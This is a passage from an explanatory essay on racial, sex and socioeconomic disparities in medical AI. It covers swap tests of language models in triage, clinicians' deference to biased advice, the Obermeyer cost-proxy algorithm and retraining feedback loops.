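### Withholding a model from some patients

If retraining does not work, a hospital can still decide not to use a model on the group for which it performs poorly. Vandersluis and Savulescu compare this option with releasing the model for everyone at once and with delaying its release until it works for everyone.

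An easier case to judge is a University of Cambridge tool that predicts how women with breast cancer will respond to treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and left men out. Men make up about 1% of breast cancer patients, and their hormones and symptoms differ, so a version for men could have recommended the wrong treatment. Delaying the tool would have denied many women its benefits without helping any men. Offering it only to women seems right, since men are no worse off than before.

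Melanoma data on dark-skinned patients are scarce for a similar reason, since about 30 light-skinned Americans get melanoma for every dark-skinned one. But melanoma is a harder case because racism against dark-skinned patients in medicine has probably made the shortage worse. Critics could compare an app for light skin only to an emergency room for white people only. Vandersluis and Savulescu answer that a hospital can admit everyone by changing a rule, but an accurate model for dark skin can't be built until the data exist. They follow the philosopher Derek Parfit in giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but not so much that these always outweigh benefits to others.

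Their conditions are that developers tell excluded patients why the tool is not for them and urgently collect the missing data, and that health services make it easier for these patients to see a trained doctor. They would release the app to everyone, with separate accuracy figures for each group, if the errors on dark skin were mostly false alarms that led to earlier treatment.

One argument against excluding some groups is that a company allowed to sell a version for the majority has less reason to pay for the harder one, and may never release the later version it promises. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this and want regulators to check that there is a scientific reason for the exclusion and that the company keeps to a timetable. They also concede that Google, then worth about $1.5 trillion, could probably have paid for representative images. In that case there would be no good reason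 for the ignorance, and it would count as epistemic deprivation by Newey and Rennick's definition, whether or not it was right to exclude anyone from the app.

Excluding a group also requires knowing who belongs to it. Skin tone varies continuously, and a model may fail on a combination of traits that nobody has identified. Software that flags unfamiliar images could help in principle, but it is often unreliable. Where clinics cannot tell the groups apart, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay using the model for everyone.

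The strongest reason to withhold a model is that patients will get something better instead, which depends on where they are. Suppose an app catches 60% of melanomas on dark skin and a dermatologist catches 80%. Withholding the app protects a patient who has an appointment with the dermatologist but harms one who has no doctor, unless the app's false reassurance would stop her from seeking help she would otherwise have found. It could therefore be reasonable to withhold the same model in London and use it in a rural clinic with no specialist.

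The argument fits the chest X-ray models poorly. Vandersluis and Savulescu limit their conclusions to diseases that are rare in the excluded group, but the patients whose disease these models most often miss include women, young adults and Black people. Together these groups make up most of the patients at many hospitals, and the Boston collection alone has more than 55,000 images of Black patients. Where the threshold causes much of the gap, a hospital could miss fewer cases by moving it, and would need a good reason to exclude these patients instead.

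## Language models given the same case with a different patient

Researchers test large language models, systems such as GPT that have learned from huge amounts of text to write answers, by changing the patient's race in a written case. They give the model two descriptions that are identical except that one says "White" and the other "Black", and compare the advice. This is easy with text, but nobody can alter an X-ray to show the same illness in a person of another race. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the same method to test employers in 2004, with CVs that differed only in the applicant's name.

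Each case is compared with itself, so a difference in the answers cannot come from one group being older or sicker, which complicated the X-ray studies. It can still come from chance, because many models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites tests in which six models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats. If changing the patient's race alters 10% of answers, that is strong evidence of an effect in the most consistent of these models but no evidence in the least consistent. The direction of the changes is also evidence, since chance should favour each group about equally often.

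### Changing who the patient is

In many of these studies, the model rates the patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which American hospitals use to decide who is seen first. The index runs from 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, to 5, for the least urgent.

According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, with a six- to sevenfold increase in mental health assessments for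 LGBTQIA+ patients.

The effect of gender depends on the model. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) changed the gender and first name in 9,346 cases based on real visits to a Boston emergency department. The share of pairs that received different urgency ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different ratings, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini 3 Flash and close to 1 for the other three models, including Nemotron, which looks more erratic than biased against women.

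Gemini changed 11.7% of its ratings when the patient's gender and name changed but only 0.4% when the case stayed the same, so chance cannot explain the result. Removing the name, age and gender cut the 11.7% to 0.5% and barely reduced the model's agreement with human ratings. Asking models to reason step by step reduced agreement with human ratings in all five models and made four of them more sensitive to gender.

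Pain has no objective test, so doctors depend on what patients tell them, and in the United States they have long undertreated pain in patients from ethnic minorities. Young and Matthews looked for this pattern in 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 56 cases and indicated race and sex with either a label or only a name. They found no significant difference in any of 1,386 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests, and they could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, since one part of the study could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

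Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added a line about the patient instead of swapping a word. They used 352 children's emergency visits and told the models to ignore such information. The table shows how often one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating when the line was added.

| Line added | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
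|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| English-speaking | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding "White" changed almost as many ratings as adding "Black", so most of the race line's effect came from adding any line at all. The lines about income and housing had a clearer effect, with the model treating a child as less urgent when they showed comfort and more urgent when they showed hardship.

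Aljohani and colleagues then trained the same model further on about 117,000 triage examples with nurses' ratings. Across all the added lines, including some on medical history, the share of changed ratings fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. The model still rated every child as more urgent when the new line described a seizure, so it had not learned to ignore all additions. Larger models did no better. GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters to Qwen's 7 billion, changed 41% of its ratings.

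Disability has had much less attention. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, mentions a 2023 experiment that found disability bias in GPT-3.5 when prompts lacked context.

### Teams of models

Some developers now arrange models in teams, hoping that discussion will cancel out individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Disparity Laundering* with five open models and 120 real emergency cases. Each team was five copies of one model. The copies first answered alone, then read some of each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The researchers tried four layouts, in which each copy could read all the others, its two neighbours in a ring, only the one before it in a chain, or only a central hub.

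SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) illustrates the swap with a 47-year-old man with chest pain, described in one version as a "47-year-old Black male". Before any discussion, the urgency rating differed between the Black and white versions in only 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. When it differed, the Black patient was usually rated more urgent, by 99 to 11 for Llama and by 63 to 26 for Phi-4, the model with the least lopsided split.

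Discussion did not remove the racial gap. All 20 combinations of model and layout rated Black patients as more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 levels. A gap of 0.06 is equivalent to moving six in every 100 patients up one level. The models' ratings differed from the hospital's by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, so their ordinary mistakes were much larger than the effect of race. But 57 of 60 runs rated Black patients as more urgent and the other three showed no gap, a pattern ordinary mistakes would not produce.

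The paper also argues that every model has some layout that amplifies its bias, but the evidence is weak. The layout cannot affect the first answers, since each copy produces its first answer before receiving the others'. Yet the gap in Mistral's first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 between layouts, a bigger difference than discussion made in any team. The researchers also counted unchanged gaps as amplified.

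Their evidence about remedies is more useful. Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting race from what it read, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the copies' ratings already reflected the patient's race. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a rerun with two models, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers use "laundering" to mean that each decision looks reasonable alone and only someone who compares both versions can see the pattern.

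The preferred remedy gives each copy of the model a different version of the patient. This reduced disagreement between copies by 67–94% when every copy could read the others' output. Deleting race before any copy reads the case is simpler. It removes the gap by design and left accuracy about the same, but it would fail if other details in the text revealed the patient's race.

### Changing how the patient writes

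The only information a model has about a patient's symptoms is the words that describe them. Experiments that change those words while keeping the patient the same therefore test more directly whether a model gives proper weight to a patient's own account.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025) rewrote messages from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 people asking for medical advice on Reddit. Some rewrites added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", some added dramatic words such as "wow" and "really", and others introduced typos, extra spaces or lower-case text. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, then advised each patient. The table shows the effect on advice to manage the problem at home, in percentage points above the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated the original message.

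| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, and writing style often mattered about as much as gender. Women also fared worse than men. After most changes, the models were more likely to tell women not to see a clinician, including women who should have seen one.

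This resembles testimonial injustice, because the same symptoms count for less when someone describes them in a certain way. But a model whose answers change because of extra spaces may be fragile rather than prejudiced. Some of the change after hedging may be reasonable, since "maybe my chest hurts" is weaker evidence than "my chest hurts". A small language model wrote the hedged and dramatic versions and may have changed some meanings, although the researchers checked its work.

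The researchers also tested models on diagnostic cases, most of them from medical exam questions. Every change, from adding typos to swapping the patient's gender, lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 percentage points. The models may have done worse on any altered copy because they had seen the original questions in training. If so, part of this drop would not occur with real patients.

People are also inconsistent, so a model's sensitivity to changes in a case should be compared with theirs. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, asked 36 medical students and four models to judge the same cases. The models' decisions changed more than the students' when the patient's gender or writing style changed, while the students' changed more when an AI had rewritten the case as a conversation or a summary. The students then recommended fewer tests and more care at home,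 which is worrying because summarising is one of the main uses of these models in hospitals. Medical students may not judge cases as experienced doctors would.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black through a name, a stated identity, earlier conversations or African American English. The changes that dialect caused in the advice correlated only moderately with those caused by the other signals, at about 0.49 on average. A test that uses only names would therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats someone who writes in dialect.

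Evidence on second-language English is even more limited. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to represent limited English, but someone writing in a second language may also choose an unexpected word for a symptom or leave one out. The interpreter line used by Aljohani and colleagues indicates that the patient speaks another language, but the description of the illness stays in fluent English.

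What other people say about a patient's symptoms can also change a model's advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports a test of the health advice tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In borderline cases, the odds that the advice changed were about 12 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is rough (3.7 to 36.6 times), but a patient whose relatives play down her symptoms may get less help from the tool.

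### When a different answer is a wrong answer

If a trait has no bearing on the decision, both versions of a case have the same right answer, so a model that gives two answers is wrong about at least one patient, who may be either one. For example, if someone needs level 2 care and the model gives level 2 to the Black version but the less urgent level 3 to the white version, the error would harm the white patient. In *Disparity Laundering*, most of the models were slightly closer to the hospital's ratings for the Black version, because they tended to underrate urgency in general.

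Wang and colleagues still regard the tilt as a harm, since it gives one group more of a limited resource and may expose its members to unnecessary tests. Whether they are right cannot be judged from the hospital's ratings, because nurses may be biased too. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a matched comparison in which African American patients got lower urgency ratings and waited longer than white patients. If the Boston nurses underrated Black patients, the models' tilt may partly offset this. But it would be a poor correction, because it depends on the label and not on whether anyone had underrated that patient.

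Aljohani and colleagues argue that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change how urgent a case is considered unless they affect its severity, but that arriving by ambulance, a recent hospital stay or danger at home sometimes should. A trait can also matter for one decision and not another. For example, homelessness does not make chest pain more or less urgent, but it is a good reason not to discharge a patient who needs bed rest.

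Swap tests show how a model reacts to a label, but not whether it has learned enough about the people the label describes. If a model knows only the typical symptoms of heart attacks in men, it may miss the same unusual case whether the patient is a man or a woman, and a swap test would find no bias. Similarly, adding the word "Black" to a description of a rash on pale skin does not test whether the model would recognise the rash on dark skin.

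### From written cases to real patients

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which people were already using. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each under 16 conditions, varying race, gender, barriers to care and whether someone played down the symptoms. They found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care, but could not rule out differences large enough to matter. The tool underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, so it would have been unsafe even if it treated all patients equally.

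OpenAI objected that the test used single prompts, whereas people use the tool in conversation and can add details. According to DHInsights, the researchers replied that a tool that fails on clear, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better on the incomplete or contradictory ones that patients give. Follow-up questions might still help some patients. None of these studies followed people who acted on the advice, and a real patient's race, income, illness and way of writing all vary together.

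Results also depend on how a test signals identity. Tonneau and colleagues found that answers changed in nearly the same way for Black and white users when the test used the same kind of signal for both (a correlation of about 0.98). When it signalled the same group in different ways, the correlation was only about 0.66. A hospital that tests a model with explicit labels may therefore learn little about how it treats patients whose records signal identity only through a name.

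Some evidence suggests that newer models are less biased. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently by race and gender on a set of cases called Q-Pain, while the pain study of 2026 found no significant differences on 50 of those cases. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* tested GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4o, by having them invent heart patients. GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of 15 conditions, and GPT-4o did so for 11. But Gemini 3 Flash, a much later model, still underrated women more often than men in *EQUITRIAGE*. The main writing-style experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and none of these studies covered the leading models of late 2026.

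## What happens to disparities when systems are in use

Tests on written cases and stored images don't show how doctors will act on a system's answers. Once a hospital installs the system, doctors may ignore its mistakes, copy them or write them into the records, so a disparity found in testing can shrink or grow. It could grow if many sites repeat the same error, managers allocate care by a bad proxy, clinicians defer to wrong outputs, or developers retrain the model on labels that reflect missed cases. The evidence is strong for bad proxies, mostly experimental for deference and largely theoretical for retraining.

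### One error in many hospitals

Different doctors make different mistakes, but a product repeats the same mistake wherever hospitals install it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of American hospitals used it, although it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Those figures are not split by patient group, so they show that an error can spread widely but not that it widened a gap between groups. The old kidney equation, however, delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years, as The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) recounts.

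If a hundred hospitals replace their own habits with one tool that has the same average gap between groups, the average gap stays the same. But patients may lose the benefit of a second opinion, and that can widen the gap in how many ill people go undiagnosed. Suppose doctors find 90% of the cases of some disease in group A and 60% in group B, and every patient sees two doctors who judge independently. Together they miss 1% of the ill people in A (0.1 × 0.1) and 16% in B (0.4 × 0.4), a gap of 15 points. If both doctors instead follow the same tool, and it is as accurate for each group as they were, the second opinion adds nothing. Then 10% of the ill people in A and 40% in B go undiagnosed, a gap of 30 points.

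Real doctors do not make independent judgments, because they have read the same textbooks and find the same cases hard. The true effect would therefore be smaller, and nobody seems to have measured it in hospitals.

### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and use software to rank patients for the limited places. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year in 2019. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had rare access to the inputs and scores of one of the most widely used tools, along with data on the patients' later health, from a large academic hospital.

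"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a hospital that used a risk score to select patients for a care programme. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

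The manufacturer had trained the software, without using race, to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, the next year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, costs were $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. The scores therefore understated Black patients' illness relative to white patients', and an auditor who checked them only against costs would have missed this bias.

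The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
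| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of these labels would look defensible to a manager, yet the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The best-known figure from the study, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The figure is a good measure of how unfair the ranking was, but the simulation used patients' actual illness, which cannot be known in advance. The model trained to predict chronic conditions is a better guide to what a hospital would gain by changing the label alone.

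Doctors could have made up for the software's bias, since they decided many of the referrals. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues call this a small correction, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Picking the people with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

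The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem, which is good evidence that the same error was present at many sites. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build on this in a later version, but the study did not follow patients to see whether more of them got help.

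It also cannot show that the software made matters worse than having no software. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of those enrolled, and doctors choosing without the software might have enrolled more of them or fewer. The spending gap predated the software, but the software added a rule under which hospitals that had spent less on Black patients would keep giving them less care than their illnesses called for.

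In the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* (2023), Obermeyer said that data on past care is powerful, but that without great care "we're going to teach algorithms bad lessons, too". Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026). That piece stresses that the context around the data determines whether an algorithm is useful and fair, but it does not claim that the problem has gone away. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) argues that American hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity. It adds that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

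### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Hospital records rarely show why a doctor agreed with a score. In an experiment, researchers can decide what advice each clinician sees, and several studies have deliberately shown clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably lose its users' trust, so the drop in practice may be smaller.

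Experience seems to protect doctors somewhat from misleading AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, used a ratio that is above 1 when the advice misleads people, and it was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays, notes that junior doctors also gain the most when the advice is right. If some groups of patients mostly see junior doctors, a tool's good and bad advice will both affect those patients more.

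A larger trial tested AI advice that was systematically wrong. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that an ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 points and that a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, their accuracy did not recover even when the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics.

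These studies show that bad advice lowers accuracy, but a disparity grows only if the advice lowers accuracy more for some patients than for others. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and to send either medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. They trained a language model to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 example sentences.

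Clinicians without AI showed no significant bias. Clinicians who read the biased model's recommendations had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police when a man was African-American instead of white, and 1.49 times the odds when he was Muslim. A third group received the same model's output only as a flag for risk of violence, with no instruction, and showed no significant bias.

The experiment produced a disparity where there had been none, which makes it the most direct evidence for this route. But each version had only 79 to 102 clinicians, and the first odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.06 to 2.25. The summaries also stated race, which may have made clinicians more careful, so they may be less fair in ordinary work than in the experiment. The evidence that wording matters is stronger. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would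 do so, whereas a biased flag had no detectable effect.

### A fair tool that widened a gap

AI advice can widen a disparity even when it is unbiased. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases to participants including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Each doctor could list up to three diagnoses, then saw an AI suggestion, which they could add to the list, put at the top or ignore. The AI was right 47% of the time, and about equally often on every skin tone.

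Without AI, dermatologists listed the correct disease in 38% of their answers and primary-care doctors in 19%. Doctors overall were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin.

With the AI, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was correct in 36% of cases, up from 27% (for the eight main diseases), and primary-care doctors' in 22%, up from 13%. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points among primary-care doctors and did not change significantly among dermatologists.

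Both kinds of doctor replaced a correct leading diagnosis with an incorrect AI suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, so deference to wrong advice was not the main cause. Groh and colleagues propose that the AI prompts doctors to consider alternatives, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, doctors' training would determine who benefits from a tool that is equally accurate for everyone.

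Diagnosis still improved for patients with dark skin. If primary-care doctors gained nine points on average and the gap grew by five, they must have gained at least about four points on dark skin. Someone who cares only about the gap would reject the tool, but a patient with dark skin who has no dermatologist would probably want her doctor to use it.

A small design choice also affected accuracy. When the researchers moved the button for replacing the top diagnosis to the bottom of the list, doctors used it less, and their leading diagnoses with AI were less accurate, by 12 percentage points among dermatologists and seven among primary-care doctors. The experiment was very different from clinical practice, since each doctor saw a single photograph and could not ask the patient anything.

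### Missed cases that become labels

The last way that systems in use can affect disparities is through the records. Suppose 10% of people in both group A and group B have a disease, and doctors again find 90% of the cases in A and 60% in B. The records will show the disease in 9% of group A and 6% of group B.

Developers now retrain a model on these records. If the model can infer a patient's group from the inputs, and doctors miss cases at random within each group, it will learn to multiply the true risk by 0.9 in A and by 0.6 in B. For two patients with the same symptoms and a true risk of 30%, it will give the patient from A a score of 27% and the patient from B a score of 18%. If the clinic tests everyone above 20%, it will test only the patient from A. Someone from A needs a true risk of about 22% to get the test, and someone from B needs about 33%.

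As with the invented blood test, checking the model against the records would not reveal the problem, because the model and the records both show 9% and 6%. If the model could not distinguish the groups and they were the same size, it would give both patients 22.5%, and both would get the test.

So far the model has only reproduced the doctors' gap. Whether the gap grows depends on what the clinic does with the predictions. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, and the clinic has 150 hours a year for testing. Doctors find one case per hour of testing until none are left. At first, they spend 90 hours on A and 60 on B. Developers retrain the model every year.

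| How the clinic uses the predicted rates | Cases found at the start (A, B) | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the hours in proportion to them | 90, 60 | 90, 60 | 90, 60 |
| Moves 10 hours a year to the group with the higher rate | 90, 60 | 100, 50 | 100, 40 |
| Ignores them and divides the hours equally | 90, 60 | 75, 75 | 75, 75 |

Dividing the hours in proportion preserves the gap indefinitely, even though it sounds fair, because each year's records repeat the previous year's pattern. The gap grows if the clinic concentrates on the group that looks sicker. After two rounds, the records show the disease in 10% of A and 4% of B, and a model trained on them will learn that it is two and a half times as common in A. An equal split produces equal recorded rates, but both are now too low, and the clinic finds fewer of the cases in A. To learn the true rate, the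 clinic could test a random sample from each group regardless of their scores, much as UK Biobank did with its volunteers.

Parts of this loop exist in practice. Groh and colleagues note that Lyme disease appears more often in white people's records than in Black people's, and warn that such figures partly reflect missed diagnoses and poor access to care. In their experiment, dermatologists' leading diagnosis of Lyme disease was right 20 percentage points less often on dark skin than on light skin. A model trained on those records could underestimate how common the disease is in Black people. The cost algorithm also learned from care that was already unequal.

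But nobody appears to have documented the whole loop, in which a clinical model changes the records, developers retrain it on those records and the gap widens. Obermeyer and colleagues did not observe any retraining. The loop may also be uncommon so far because many products rarely change. NarxCare's overdose score was still in general use years after its data had gone out of date, and few of the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had an approved plan for changes. The risk will rise if frequent retraining becomes normal. The loop could also narrow the gap, since a tool that made doctors test more people in B would add the missing cases to the records.

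### The gap without AI

A tool that works less well for some groups can still be an improvement, because care without it is unequal too. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 808 American women eligible for cholesterol-lowering statins, in which Black women had about half the odds of reporting that they took them (odds ratio 0.53). *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review, found several studies in which patients from ethnic minorities were less likely to get diagnostic scans, and software that reads scans cannot help patients who never get one.

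The effect of a tool on a disparity is therefore a difference between two gaps:

change = (A − B with the tool) − (A − B without it)

Here A and B are the results for each group, such as the share of ill people whom doctors diagnose. Most tests of models measure only the model's own gap, which is not in this formula.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned fifty American doctors to watch an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describe chest pain. The doctors answered four questions, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. The gap in the woman's favour went from 16 points to 15.

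This result counts against the idea that AI advice always widens gaps, but the study was small. With 25 doctors for each patient, it could have missed a moderate widening. It also used only one case, and for two of the questions every doctor saw the same prepared answer, so that advice could not favour either patient. Answers also change between versions of a model. In May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a test within two or three days for this patient, when the correct answer was the emergency department.

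In the skin experiment, AI narrowed the gap between primary-care doctors and dermatologists. Without AI, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 14 percentage points more often than primary-care doctors'. With the 47%-accurate AI, primary-care doctors came within five points of dermatologists working alone. Primary-care doctors who saw a version that the researchers had artificially improved to 84% accuracy did four points better than unaided dermatologists. So the same tool can reduce inequality between patients with and without access to a dermatologist, and increase it between light- and dark-skinned patients of the same primary-care doctor.

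Doctors also often fail patients with rare diseases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that working with an AI agent helped doctors most with rare diseases, where they were weakest unaided, and evened out their accuracy between common and rare diseases. However, doctors sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published that year found that clinicians using language models beat clinicians working alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varied a lot and many of the underlying studies were at risk of bias.

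The cost algorithm, if corrected to rank patients by health, would also direct more help to Black patients than the doctors at that hospital did. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* warns that clinicians may trust a new tool too much or resist it because it is new, and that both habits distort attempts to measure its effects.

### Three devices tested on patients' health

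Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated cases. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched the FDA's records, the American trials registry and the medical literature for real-patient studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
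| Patient outcomes, such as deaths, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Only nine reported any results by subgroup. Five did so for sex, four for age, three for race or ethnicity and none for language. Many trials also excluded people whom hospitals will use the devices on. About 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, and neurology trials in particular often excluded people with mental impairments and people who did not speak English.

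The count of devices with published evidence on patients' health may be somewhat too low. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed a trial that a university ran later. Their automated literature search relied on the names of devices and manufacturers. But even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would have no such evidence.

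Diagnostic software may not need an outcome trial if doctors already know that treating the disease early saves lives and there is good evidence that the software finds it earlier. But accuracy figures cannot predict how doctors will respond to the software. In the skin experiment, a tool that was equally accurate for everyone widened a gap because of how doctors used it.

Measuring disparities takes even larger trials. Suppose a trial has just enough patients to detect a tool's average benefit, split evenly between two groups. Detecting a difference between the groups as large as that average benefit would take about four times as many patients, because each group's result rests on half the data and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both results. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that a tool helps patients on average but much too small to show whether it helps both groups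 equally.

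## Medical records, patients' accounts and living conditions

A diagnostic tool can use only what reaches it through a sensor, a form or a medical record, however large its trial. That is a small part of what patients know about being ill. Much of the rest belongs to what philosophers call the life-world, a person's everyday experience and circumstances.

### Two voices in the consulting room

Edmund Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology (the study of experience from the first-person point of view), used the term "lifeworld" in the 1930s for the world as people know it before science measures it. He thought that scientists depend on this world but tend to forget it.

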